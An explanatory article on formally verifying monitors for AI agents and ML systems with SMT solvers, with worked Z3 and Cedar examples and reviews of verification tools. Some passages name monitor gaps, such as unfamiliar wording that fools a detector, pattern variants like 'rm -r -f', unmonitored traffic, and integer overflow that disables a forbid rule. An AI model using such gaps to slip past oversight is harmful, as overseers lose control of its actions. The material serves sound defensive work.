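# Verifying machine-learning monitors with SMT solvers: what can be encoded and what needs other arguments

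## What a monitor is and what a solver's proof says

A machine-learning monitor is software that observes a model or an agent while it runs, scores the observations, sorts the scores into levels and may trigger a response. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending mail. Engineers add monitors because tests before release cannot cover every situation a learned system will meet. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, treats monitoring as an extension of testing into actual use. But a monitor is also a program and can have bugs. A gap between two thresholds or a reversed comparison can leave a dangerous case without an alarm, and tests of the monitor may never hit that case.

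Formal verification offers a stronger check than testing. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, define it as any rigorous mathematical method for reasoning logically about a system's behaviour and giving guarantees about stated properties. They sorted 46 studies into eight families of method, one of which relies on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver decides whether any values make a logical formula true. The formula can involve numbers, bit-vectors (fixed-length rows of bits), strings and similar data. Once an engineer has translated a monitor's scoring code into such a formula, the solver can establish some facts about the code for every allowed input at once. It cannot establish others, for reasons that are easiest to see by looking at the parts of a monitor.

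### The parts of a monitor

In the basic architecture that Naveed and colleagues describe, the monitor first captures the inputs and predictions of a machine-learning component. Some monitors also take in other data, such as readings from an aircraft's position sensors or the commands an agent proposes to run.

A learned detector turns part of this data into a number or a label. The detector is a trained model, so nobody wrote down the rule it follows. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that judge an agent's plan in advance, uses a language model as the detector and instructs it to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning the model has no idea either way. The monitor also has rule signals, which come from hand-written code, such as a match against a list of banned phrases or a check on whether a command touches files outside the project folder.

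The monitor then combines these signals into one score, often by a weighted sum, and uses thresholds to divide the scores into levels. It may also store information from earlier inputs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that handles email and payments under a rule that transfers to any one recipient must stay below a daily cap. To apply that rule, a monitor has to keep a running total for each recipient, because checking each transfer alone isn't enough.

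The last step is the response, in which the monitor may block an action, rewrite it, or pass it to a person. It may also act after the event, as OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents did. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which staff then reviewed. No real conversation triggered the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own staff trying to provoke bad behaviour.

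The example monitor is a small one for a coding agent, with all of these parts. It takes three inputs:

- p, the output of a learned detector, anywhere from 0 to 1
- r, a rule flag, which is 1 if the agent's command matches a forbidden pattern and 0 otherwise
- a, an anomaly rate from 0 to 1, such as the share of recent actions that look unusual for this agent

The score is s = 0.5p + 0.3r + 0.2a. A score is low below 0.4, medium from 0.4 to below 0.7, and high at 0.7 or more. Two high scores in a row raise an alarm, which only a person can reset.

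Suppose the agent proposes a command that the detector rates at 0.8 and that matches a forbidden pattern, while its recent behaviour has been ordinary. Then p = 0.8, r = 1 and a = 0, and

s = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7.

The level is high because the score is exactly 0.7 and the programmer wrote "at least 0.7". With "greater than 0.7", the same command would count as medium. Without the rule flag, the score drops to 0.4, the lowest score that counts as medium. The weights also prevent a detector from producing a high level on its own, since it contributes only 0.5 even at full certainty. That may or may not be a sensible design, but someone should be aware of it.

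### Kinds of monitor in current use

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors for learned components in vehicles and aircraft by what they check. An operational-design-domain monitor checks that the system is working under the conditions its engineers designed it for. An out-of-distribution monitor rejects inputs that differ from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs that this particular model is making a mistake.

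Three monitors, each of a different kind, check a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that six numbers are within set ranges, for example that the distance to the runway is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles and the roll angle is within 10 degrees either way. The second computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags the image if any of them falls outside a range fitted to the training images. The third records the values in the model's last layer when its detections are correct, draws boxes around those values, and checks whether later values fall inside them. A single monitor can therefore combine learned and hand-written parts. The second monitor's limits come from data, but ordinary code compares a brightness value with its limits, and an SMT solver can handle that code.

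The most common monitor for language models is the guardrail classifier, a model that labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. *UniGuard* (2026) names Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 among the widely used ones. It also names AgentDoG, which classifies whole agent traces, where the risk may come from tool use spread over many steps. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 18 guardrail models, includes Octopus, which returns a numerical safety score as well as a label, and YuFeng-XGuard, which adds a risk category. A rescaled score can serve as p in the example monitor, but a label alone can supply only 0 or 1.

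Agent action monitors inspect what an agent does rather than what it writes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses "monitor" only for this kind. It defines a guard as something that examines an output before anyone uses it, and a monitor as something that examines actions during a run and can stop the run. Ray uses "guardrail" and "monitor" almost interchangeably. Ray's wider usage is more convenient for verification because guards and monitors use the same arithmetic and thresholds.

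### How an SMT solver works

An SMT solver is built around a solver for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to find values that make the whole formula true or to show that none exist. Trying every combination is impractical for large formulas, because each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. Modern SAT solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what the guess forces, and repeat until they reach a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, they find a small set of guesses that cannot all hold, add that fact to the formula as a new clause, and return to an earlier guess. The new clause can rule out many other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

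SAT variables can only be true or false, so an SMT solver combines a SAT search with theory solvers, each of which handles one kind of data, such as numbers. The SAT search treats a statement such as "x > 0" as a true-or-false variable, and a theory solver for arithmetic checks whether any actual numbers fit the truth values the search has assigned.

Bjørner and Nachmanson give a small example in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*. The formula requires that x > 0 or y > 0 (or both), and also that x + y < 0. The second requirement has no alternative, so x + y < 0 must be true. Say the search guesses that x > 0 is true, and then that y > 0 is true. These guesses satisfy the formula's logical structure, but the arithmetic solver rejects them because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum. It returns the clause "not x > 0, or not y > 0". The search keeps that clause, takes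 back its last guess and sets y > 0 to false. The arithmetic constraints can now be met, for instance with x = 1 and y = −2, so the formula is satisfiable. The arithmetic solver can also prevent the bad guess by deducing that y > 0 must be false as soon as x > 0 is set to true.

For linear arithmetic, where variables are only multiplied by constants and added together, the solver that Bjørner and Nachmanson describe keeps a table of equations with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. It then uses a version of the simplex method from optimisation to test whether some point satisfies all the equations and bounds. For bit-vectors, it uses a cruder method, expanding every operation into true-or-false variables, one per bit, for the SAT search to handle. The example monitor's score is linear, so it falls under linear arithmetic, the easier of the two.

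The examples here use Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. Work on it began in 2006 with program verification in mind (Microsoft Research, *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover*), and the first release followed in 2007 (de Moura, Bjørner and Wintersteiger, 2016). The current version is 5.4.1, dated 11 November 2026 (Z3 Theorem Prover Project, *an efficient SMT solver library*).

Z3 returns one of three answers. According to the guide *Z3 API in Python*, *sat* means that the solver found a solution, *unsat* means that no solution exists, and *unknown* means that the solver failed to determine whether one exists. After *sat*, a further command returns the solution, which the guide *Basic Commands* calls a model (unrelated to a machine-learning model). An *unknown* supports no conclusion about the formula, so it is not a weak form of *unsat*. It may result from a time limit or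 a kind of arithmetic for which no complete method exists.

### Proof by failed search for a counterexample

A solver looks for values that make a formula true. A claim about a monitor usually has the opposite shape: for every allowed input, some property P holds. The bridge between the two is that P holds for every allowed input exactly when no allowed input breaks it. With A(x) for "x is an allowed input", this is

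∀x (A(x) → P(x)) if and only if ¬∃x (A(x) ∧ ¬P(x)).

The engineer gives the solver a counterexample query, A(x) ∧ ¬P(x), which describes an allowed input that breaks the property. If the answer is *unsat*, no such input exists and the property holds for the formula. If the answer is *sat*, the satisfying assignment is a concrete input that breaks the property, and the engineer can run it through the real code.

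Take a property that the hand calculation above suggests: whenever the rule flag is 1 and the detector gives at least 0.8, the level is high. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the query looks like this:

```
(declare-const p Real)
(declare-const r Real)
(declare-const a Real)
(define-fun s () Real (+ (* 0.5 p) (* 0.3 r) (* 0.2 a)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 p 1.0) (<= 0.0 a 1.0)))
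(assert (or (= r 0.0) (= r 1.0)))
(assert (and (= r 1.0) (>= p 0.8)))
(assert (< s 0.7))
(check-sat)
```

The first three lines declare the inputs, and the fourth defines the score. The next two restrict the inputs to allowed values. The property's condition follows, and the last assertion encodes the failure, which is a score below 0.7 and therefore a level that is not high. Operators come before their arguments, so `(* 0.5 p)` means 0.5 times p.

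The solver returns *unsat*, and a reader can check this by hand. Since p ≥ 0.8, 0.5p is at least 0.4. The rule flag adds 0.3, and 0.2a cannot be negative, so the sum is at least 0.7, which contradicts the last assertion. The solver finds the same kind of contradiction from the same bounds. Proofs that a score stays in range, or that each score gets exactly one level, follow the same pattern with a different last assertion.

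Loosening the condition from p ≥ 0.8 to p ≥ 0.79 makes the property false, so the solver returns *sat*. One counterexample is p = 0.79 with r = 1 and a = 0, where the score is 0.695 and the level is medium.

Random testing would probably not reveal that the loosened property is false. Suppose a tester sets r to 1 and draws 1,000 random pairs of p and a, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pairs that break the property form a thin triangle, with p between 0.79 and 0.8 and a below 0.025, which covers one eight-thousandth of the square of possible pairs. The chance that all 1,000 tests miss it is about 88%. The original property is true, but passing any number of random tests would not prove it. Testing every pair is impractical because p and a can each take more than 10^18 values between 0 and 1 as standard 64-bit numbers.

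A careful tester would have tried values near the boundary and found p = 0.79 at once. With three inputs and one formula, a person can see where the problem must be, but this gets harder as rules and special cases are added. Microsoft Research reports that an engineer, Andrew Helwer, used Z3 to check that new firewalls for Microsoft's cloud service gave the same security and availability as the old ones. The check took less than a second, and Helwer estimated that the same job would otherwise have taken a computer millions of years. Tests still have the advantage of running the real program. The solver's result is about the formula, and it applies to the program only if the translation is faithful and the solver is free of error.

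### Safety properties

The property in the query concerns a single input, but many useful claims about a monitor concern a whole run, which is a sequence of states. One example is "The alarm never clears unless a person resets it." This is a safety property, which informally means that it requires some bad thing never to happen. Leslie Lamport introduced the term in 1977 in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

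*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this exact. It treats a property as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P reaches some point after which every possible continuation is also outside P. For example, if the alarm clears at step 40 with no reset, the first 40 steps are enough to show a violation, whatever happens later. "A person eventually answers every alarm" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the answer might still come. It is a liveness property, and liveness properties need different proofs.

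A safety property need not have anything to do with harm, and Alpern and Schneider include first-come-first-served among their examples. A monitor could satisfy every safety property written for it and still let an agent delete a database, if none of those properties prohibited the deletion. Safety properties are useful for a solver because every violation occurs within finitely many steps, which a formula can describe. The single-input property above is the simplest case, because its violation takes one step.

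### Three separate questions

A claim that a monitor is "verified" could mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support for the others.

Solvers do best at checking whether the scoring code is right, including the weighted sum, the thresholds and the logic of the alarm. Two of Ray's rules for the payments assistant, the daily cap and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission, involve only data that code can compare and count. A third forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. The list of recipients is easy to check, but deciding whether a text contains personal information takes judgment, and Ray assigns that decision to a fallible detector.

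Proofs about the code don't establish whether the detector is right. Suppose an agent proposes a destructive command in unfamiliar wording, the detector gives it p = 0.1, and neither of the other signals responds. The score is 0.05 and the level is low, as the code prescribes, so the command goes through even though every proof about the code still holds. Ray describes a detector's quality by two rates, how often it flags a harmless case and how often it misses a real violation, and both depend on the mix of cases it receives. Evidence that a detector is right therefore comes mostly from measurement, which can have weaknesses that are easy to overlook. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but it compares the monitor only with incidents that people had already noticed.

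Amer and colleagues prove that better engineering cannot always close this gap. If a language model can produce any finite string, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. In general, no such algorithm exists for a policy about what code will do when run, and without one, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. They add that this result does not show how often a guard errs in practice, so a guard with a low error rate in ordinary use remains possible.

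Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a named set of actions if it observes every action of a running program and can halt any of them before it happens. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting that condition. A query over p, r and a cannot test whether some actions bypass the monitor, because those actions never produce a p, an r or an a. In the runway experiment, for example, Dario and colleagues corrupted 2,212 test images in 15 ways, including blur, fog and noise, but left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged. The range checks read only position and attitude, so they could not detect any of the corruption, even if their code was correct. OpenAI put the share of internal coding traffic outside its monitor's coverage at under 0.1%, mostly from bespoke or local setups. With tens of millions of agent runs, that could still mean thousands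 that the monitor never scored.

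## Turning monitor code into formulas

An expression such as 0.5p + 0.3r + 0.2a goes into a solver almost unchanged. A running monitor also has branches, loops, input checks and calls to other software, and each of these needs its own translation.

### From a Python function to a formula

This function computes the level in the example monitor, and one of its lines contains a mistake.

```python
def level(p, flagged, a):
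    if not (0 <= p <= 1 and 0 <= a <= 1):
        raise ValueError
    r = 1 if flagged else 0
    s = 0
    for weight, signal in ((0.5, p), (0.3, r), (0.2, a)):
        s = s + weight * signal
    if s >= 0.7:
        return "high"
    elif s >= 0.4:
        return "medium"
    elif s > 0:
        return "low"
```

While the function runs, s takes four values in turn, but a variable in a formula has only one value. The translation therefore gives every assignment its own variable, a form that compiler writers call static single assignment. The loop always runs three times, so its body can simply appear three times:

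s0 = 0, s1 = s0 + 0.5p, s2 = s1 + 0.3r, s3 = s2 + 0.2a.

A branch becomes an if-then-else term, written `ite` in SMT-LIB. The term `(ite c x y)` equals x when c is true and y when c is false. For example, if the code sets r to 1.0 when `flagged` is true and to 0.0 otherwise, r becomes `(ite flagged 1.0 0.0)`. If a variable changes in only one branch, the term uses its old value for the other branch.

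A call can also end without returning a level. The function may raise an exception, or finish without reaching a return statement, in which case Python returns the empty value `None`. The formula needs a value for each of these endings. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes a system that checks AI-written code against the request behind it. The system assigns one number to an ordinary result, one to each expected exception, one to any other exception or a timeout, and one to a result of the wrong type. The example needs five outcomes: the three levels, `failed` for the exception and `missing` for the absent return.

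```
(declare-datatypes ((Outcome 0))
  (((high) (medium) (low) (missing) (failed))))
(declare-const p Real)
(declare-const flagged Bool)
(declare-const a Real)
(define-fun ok () Bool (and (<= 0.0 p 1.0) (<= 0.0 a 1.0)))
(define-fun r () Real (ite flagged 1.0 0.0))
(define-fun s0 () Real 0.0)
(define-fun s1 () Real (+ s0 (* 0.5 p)))
(define-fun s2 () Real (+ s1 (* 0.3 r)))
(define-fun s3 () Real (+ s2 (* 0.2 a)))
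(define-fun out () Outcome
  (ite (not ok) failed
  (ite (>= s3 0.7) high
  (ite (>= s3 0.4) medium
  (ite (> s3 0.0) low missing)))))
(assert ok)
(assert (= out missing))
(check-sat)
```

The last two assertions require an input that passes the check but gets no level. The solver returns *sat* with p = 0, a = 0 and no flag, which is the only such input. The programmer wrote `elif s > 0` where a plain `else` was needed, and with that line corrected the solver returns *unsat*. Tests could easily miss the bug because a learned detector seldom outputs exactly 0. Later code that looks up the level in a table would then crash on `None`.

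The input check appears in the formula twice, as an outcome and as an assumption. Assuming `ok` is reasonable because the function enforces the limits itself. If the limits were only in a comment, the same assertion would exclude the case where a detector returns 1.2, even though the real code would still score it. Even with the check, the agent's action goes ahead without a level if the calling code catches every exception and continues.

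Some translators, including Shashank's, follow each path through the function separately and record the conditions that lead to it. Each path gives a simple formula, but ten independent `if` statements in a row give 1,024 paths, whereas the other method needs only ten `ite` terms. With either method, the formula's arithmetic can differ from the program's. The formula above, for example, uses exact real numbers, whereas Python rounds floating-point numbers.

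### Constructs that encode directly and constructs that need care

Comparisons, logical operators and linear sums all have direct counterparts in SMT-LIB. The smaller of x and y is `(ite (<= x y) x y)`, and the larger is `(ite (<= x y) y x)`. A monitor might use a table to give delete commands a weight of 0.3, network commands 0.2 and read commands 0. A finite table like this becomes a chain of `ite` terms, one per row. The last arm of the chain must represent a command that is not in the table, for which Python either raises an exception or uses a default, depending on how the programmer wrote the lookup.

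Lists are harder to encode because a formula has a fixed number of variables and a list can grow. Shashank represents a list or string by its length and a fixed number of slots, with every slot beyond the length set to zero. A claim about all the elements then becomes one condition per slot.

Suppose the monitor computes a by dividing the number of unusual recent actions by the number of recent actions. Division by a variable is not linear, but if there are at most 20 actions, the formula can treat each list length as a separate case and divide by a constant. The empty list needs its own outcome because Python raises an exception on division by zero. If the code itself keeps only the last 20 actions, the limit excludes no possible case. Otherwise the proof doesn't cover longer lists, where there may be a bug. Shashank compared 2,263 results from running code on large sets of chosen inputs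 with what a solver could establish beyond those sets. The solver confirmed 2,245 of them for every input. It confirmed another eleven only up to a bound, and four of those fail beyond it. The remaining seven fail on inputs that the chosen sets had missed.

SMT solvers can reason about strings, but matching against regular expressions is difficult enough that Shashank's translator rejects it. An engineer can leave the pattern match outside the formula and represent only its result as a variable, like `flagged` in the example. The proof then holds whether or not the pattern matches, but it cannot establish that the pattern matches the right commands. For example, a pattern for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, misses the equivalent `rm -r -f`.

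A dictionary can be encoded as the sequence of writes made to it. To look up a key, the formula compares it with the key in the latest write, then with the one before, and so on until it finds a match. This would suit the payments monitor that Ray describes, which keeps a running total for each recipient. The sequence grows with every payment, so the engineer again needs either a bound on its length or a proof that works one step at a time.

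### Calls that become free inputs

Some calls have no usable translation. The answer to a network request depends on another machine, the time depends on a clock, and a compiled library may be too large to encode. The translation replaces the result of such a call with a free input, a variable that can take any value within its type or range, so the proof covers whatever the call might return. The detector's score p entered the query this way. Shashank handles outside services similarly. Each call takes the next value from a series of free variables, and a call that can fail splits the path in two, one of which receives the exception.

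Leaving the result of a library call unconstrained in the formula can cause false alarms. For example, if the monitor calls a function to round the score to two decimal places, the solver may report a counterexample in which 0.1 rounds to 0.9. The engineer can require the result to lie within 0.005 of the score, but the proof then depends on the library meeting that requirement. If a function always returns the same result for the same argument, the engineer can represent it with an uninterpreted function, a symbol about which the solver assumes only that equal arguments give equal results.

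The encoding needs a new variable for each clock reading. If the monitor subtracts two readings to find the time since its last alarm, the solver may return a counterexample with a negative interval. The counterexample may be real if the monitor uses Python's `time.time()`, which can go backwards when someone resets the system clock. Assuming that readings never decrease is justified only if the monitor uses a clock that cannot go backwards, such as `time.monotonic()`.

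A library call may also change data that the monitor uses afterwards, such as a list. If the formula frees only the returned value, it still contains the old list, and a proof from it may be wrong. The formula must also free everything else the call could change.

### Verifying a model or the code itself

An engineer who writes the formula by hand, as above, verifies a model of the monitor. The model can be short and readable because it leaves out logging, parsing and error messages. But it can stop matching the code. If a programmer changes a threshold from 0.7 to 0.75 and nobody updates the formula, the old proof still succeeds. Code-level verifiers avoid this by deriving the formula from the program, but each supports only part of the program's language.

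ESBMC, a verifier for several languages, can process Python. According to its documentation, it converts the source into a program whose control flow consists of jumps, gives each assignment its own variable, and sends the resulting formula to a solver. Python does not fix a variable's type in advance, so the tool must infer it. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey by the tool's developers, states that the tool rejects or over-approximates any path on which a type stays ambiguous. The developers also report that it found previously unknown bugs in the Python reference implementation of Ethereum's consensus protocol.

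ESBMC's *Supported Features* lists the branches, arithmetic and logical operators that `level` uses. However, according to ESBMC's *Limitations*, ESBMC cannot yet loop over a tuple (a fixed list in round brackets), so the loop in `level` would need rewriting. According to the same page, ESBMC accepts dictionary comprehensions, a compact way to build a dictionary, but raises an error at every later lookup, so it can report a failure that the real program doesn't have. ESBMC's documentation includes an example similar to the bug in `level`, in which a grading function returns A to D for scores of 60 or more and nothing for lower scores. ESBMC reports the missing return, but it makes this check only when the programmer has declared a return type, which `level` lacks.

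CrossHair, another Python tool, runs the real function instead of translating its source. It replaces ordinary arguments with symbolic values, which are Python objects that stand for unknown numbers or strings, and uses Z3 to explore the paths the function could take. This lets it handle user-defined classes and much of the standard library, according to CrossHair's project page. It analyses only deterministic code in top-level functions and classes, and the symbolic values are imperfect copies of real ones. CrossHair's *Limitations* also states that finding no counterexample does not guarantee the property, so a report should present a clean run as evidence from a thorough search rather than as a proof.

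Shashank's translator covers a smaller part of Python and is meant to produce proofs that hold for all inputs. It accepts loops over a literal tuple, helper functions, `min`, `max`, `abs`, and whole-number division by positive constants. It rejects non-integer numbers, values whose type depends on the path, and calls to functions outside this subset. It therefore accepts the loop in `level` but rejects the decimal weights. The programmer could express p and a as whole percentages, set r to 0 or 100, and compare 5p + 3r + 2a with 400 and 700. This multiplies the score by 1,000 and makes every value an integer.

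Kani is the most established of these tools for monitors in Rust. It translates the Rust compiler's intermediate form of the program and applies bounded model checking, which unrolls loops up to a chosen number of iterations and checks every run within that limit. Rust's type system already prevents many memory errors, so the verifier is left to check for problems such as arithmetic overflow and failed assertions. *ESBMC* describes Kani as mature but without support for concurrency or k-induction, a technique that can extend a result to any number of iterations. ESBMC's developers are not neutral on this, because their tool competes with Kani for Rust.

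Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes each function and the conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and the verifier uses an SMT solver to check them. Dafny can then generate code in languages such as Python and Java. It does not translate an existing Python monitor, so someone would have to rewrite the scoring code in Dafny. The detector and the network client would stay outside the Dafny code, and the proof would assume that they meet their declared conditions.

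### Tying the formula to the running code

The best-documented way of keeping a hand-written model consistent with production code comes from Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application. Hicks, in *Cedar*, describes models of its main components in Dafny. The developers later moved to Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain why they did not verify the production code, which is in Rust. They judged that Kani and similar tools could not yet handle enough of Rust's standard library or scale reliably. They also considered generating the production code from Lean, but few programmers know Lean, and the generated C code would be hard to debug. The Lean model of the request evaluator has 897 lines, compared with 4,877 in Rust.

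Differential random testing checks whether the model and the production code agree. A program generates millions of inputs, runs each one through both versions, and reports any disagreement. Cedar's developers run each kind of test for six hours every day. Comparing the two versions found ten bugs, and random tests of the Rust code alone found another 11. In one case the Rust code accepted a format for internet addresses that the model did not, and in another the model was at fault because it rejected a valid address. The two versions also disagreed about the length of a string, which can be counted in bytes, Unicode code points or visible characters. The developers eventually dropped that feature. A monitor that flags messages over a certain length could have the same problem if its model and its code count differently.

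The method depends heavily on the inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues did not generate rules and requests independently, because such rules would probably refer to things that do not exist and would mostly exercise the error handling. Even a generator that respected types produced conditions that were just "true" or "false" 35.5% of the time. The tests also missed several bugs, including one in which Cedar's validator never finished on certain inputs. The developers found that bug while trying to prove that the validator always terminates.

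In the example monitor, a likely disagreement is that the model uses "at least 0.7" where the code uses "greater than 0.7". Random decimal inputs would almost never produce a score of exactly 0.7, so differential testing would probably miss the difference. A solver can generate the missing test if the engineer adds the constraint s = 0.7. Shashank uses Z3 this way for strings and lists, to find inputs on each boundary and one step to either side. For numbers, the tests include every constant in the code and its immediate neighbours.

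Shashank also checks each automatic translation before relying on it. The formula must give the same result as the real function on every chosen input, and a single mismatch blocks the proof. For a shop's checkout function, this meant about 1.36 million calls. Passing is strong evidence that the translation is faithful, although the check covers only the chosen inputs.

Replay checks a counterexample by running it on the real code. If the code misbehaves, the bug is real, even if the translation contains mistakes. If the code behaves correctly, either the translation is wrong or a free input took a value that cannot occur. An *unsat* answer comes with no counterexample to replay, so if the translation leaves out a branch that contains a bug, the solver can return *unsat* and no later step will expose the error. A successful proof therefore needs better evidence that the translation is correct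 than a counterexample does.

### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

The strongest evidence would be a proof that the translation is correct for every program. Amazon made such a proof feasible for its policy language, Cedar, by restricting the language. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request based on who makes it, the action, the resource and other data called the context. The system allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. *Prove It, Part 2*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a product that checks every tool call by an AI agent against such policies before the call runs, so a set of Cedar policies can act as an agent monitor.

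*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language without general loops, stored variables or side effects. Policies can add, subtract and compare integers, but can multiply them only by constants. Text patterns can use a simple wildcard but not full regular expressions. A validator checks types in advance, so the translator knows whether each value is, for instance, a string, a set or a 64-bit integer.

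One difficulty was the hierarchy of users and groups. Groups can belong to other groups, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. Stating this rule for every possible group requires a quantified formula, which can make a solver time out or return *unknown*. The translator instead states the rule only for the finitely many users and groups that a policy can refer to, and Cutler and colleagues prove that this is enough.

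The resulting encoding is sound, so the property holds whenever the solver finds no counterexample. It is also complete, so every counterexample corresponds to a possible request, and decidable, so a correct solver with enough time can always reach an answer. Torlak (2026) points out in *SymCert* that Zelkova, Amazon's older analyser for its cloud access policies, is sound but not complete. It can raise false alarms, yet it still runs a billion times a day.

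The integer version of the example score fits into Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { 5 * context.p + 3 * context.r + 2 * context.a >= 700 };
```

This rule is meant to block every action with a high score, but it can fail when the arithmetic overflows. Cedar treats integer overflow as an error and ignores any policy that produces one. If p were 2 × 10^18, then 5p would exceed the largest 64-bit integer, Cedar would ignore the forbid rule, and a permit rule could allow the action. Cedar's translator represents each result as either a value or an error, so an analysis can find this case. Range checks on the three inputs, placed before the sum, would fix this problem.

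AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an easy mistake. A photo-sharing policy lets people see their own photos and other people's public photos. A developer splits it into simpler rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The analyser reports that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. *AutoCedar* (2026) applies the same comparison to policies written by a language model. Many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar policies, and when a comparison fails, the analyser returns a specific request that the two policies treat differently.

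These analyses are fast, at least on small examples. Cutler and colleagues took 75.1 milliseconds on average to encode and solve a comparison of two policy sets. Torlak ran about 1,500 queries on eight example applications with 2 to 15 policies each. The median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The tool found redundant or overshadowed policies in three of the eight applications.

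Torlak also proved in Lean that the translator is correct for the full language. An earlier attempt in Dafny had produced about 8,000 lines of fragile, hard-to-maintain proof for only part of the language. The Lean proofs took 505 hours and revealed subtle bugs, some of them in how errors pass from one expression to another. Torlak claims less than AWS, which promised when announcing the open-source version that analysis results will exactly match a policy's behaviour in production. The theorems assume that the solver is correct, and the production service runs a Rust version of the analyser, which developers test daily against the Lean version.

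In return for this, Cedar gives up much of its expressive power. Cutler and colleagues compare it with Rego, a popular policy language that allows recursive rules and much richer searches through text and data. Rego is based on Datalog, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. For a monitor, the greatest loss is memory. A Cedar policy can forbid a payment when the day's total exceeds a cap, but the application has to keep that total and pass it in as context. The analyser covers every total the application might pass, but its proof doesn't show that the application added correctly.

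## Proving bounds, totality, partition and monotonicity

Engineers mostly want to prove four things about a monitor's scoring code. The score stays in its range (a bound), every allowed input gets a result (totality), each input gets exactly one level (partition), and worse evidence never lowers the level (monotonicity). Each can be written as a counterexample query in only a few lines, but it is hard to state the property so that *unsat* proves what the reader will think it proves.

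### Bounds

The simplest bound for the example monitor is that every allowed input x gives a score between 0 and 1:

∀x (A(x) → 0 ≤ s(x) ≤ 1).

The negated query is A(x) ∧ (s(x) < 0 ∨ s(x) > 1). In SMT-LIB, the declarations, the score and the range checks are the same as in the earlier query about the rule flag, and only the ending changes:

```
(assert (or (< s 0.0) (> s 1.0)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns *unsat*. None of the three terms can be negative, so the score cannot fall below 0. Multiplying p ≤ 1 by 0.5, r ≤ 1 by 0.3 and a ≤ 1 by 0.2, then adding the results, gives s ≤ 1, which contradicts s > 1. Whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of this kind yields a contradiction. The proof depends on the weights being nonnegative and summing to 1. If a programmer raises only the weight of a, from 0.2 to 0.3, the solver returns p = r = a = 1, with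 a score of 1.1.

The proof also depends on the range check on p. Without it, the solver can return p = 1.2, r = 1 and a = 1, which again gives 1.1. This does little damage because the level is high anyway. A negative p is more dangerous because it can make the score too low. Some classifiers return a raw number instead of a probability, perhaps −3 for an input they classify as safe. With p = −3, the score is −1 even when the rule flag is up and every recent action is unusual, so the level is low. With the range check, those two signals guarantee a score of at least 0.5 and therefore at least a medium level.

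Other bounds test what the designer believes about the monitor. For example, the designer might believe that a high level requires the rule flag. The query to check this sets r = 0 and s ≥ 0.7, and the solver returns *sat* with p = 1 and a = 1, the only input that contradicts the belief. Without the flag, the other two signals add up to at most 0.7, and "high" includes 0.7.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for rating the risk of AI agents, uses a score similar in form. It multiplies an agent's impact by its autonomy, which gives at most 50 points, and rates its access to tools out of 20. The score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.4 times the second, so it cannot exceed 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Tools contribute at most 8 points to the score, and the paper concludes that a large set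 of tools alone cannot lift an agent above Tier 3.

Adding tools does not change the tier of an agent with almost no impact or autonomy, but it can change the tier of other agents. An agent with impact 5 and autonomy 3 scores 9 without tools, which is Tier 3, and 17 with the maximum tool score, which is Tier 2. A solver would therefore refute the claim that tools never change an agent's tier, but would prove it if the claim were limited to agents with almost no impact or autonomy. The engineer has to decide which claim is meant before writing the query.

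### Totality

Totality means that every allowed input produces one of the levels:

∀x (A(x) → out(x) ∈ {low, medium, high}).

The negated query is A(x) ∧ out(x) ∉ {low, medium, high}. A query of this kind found the missing return in `level` at p = 0 and a = 0 with no flag.

An engineer can easily prove totality by accident, because every function in SMT-LIB has a value for every argument, while a Python function may end without returning a level. If the formula allows only the three levels as outcomes, the query is *unsat* whatever the code does. The query is informative only if the formula also allows the outcomes `missing` and `failed`. SMT-LIB has had a command for declaring such a list of outcomes since version 2.6, described in *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026).

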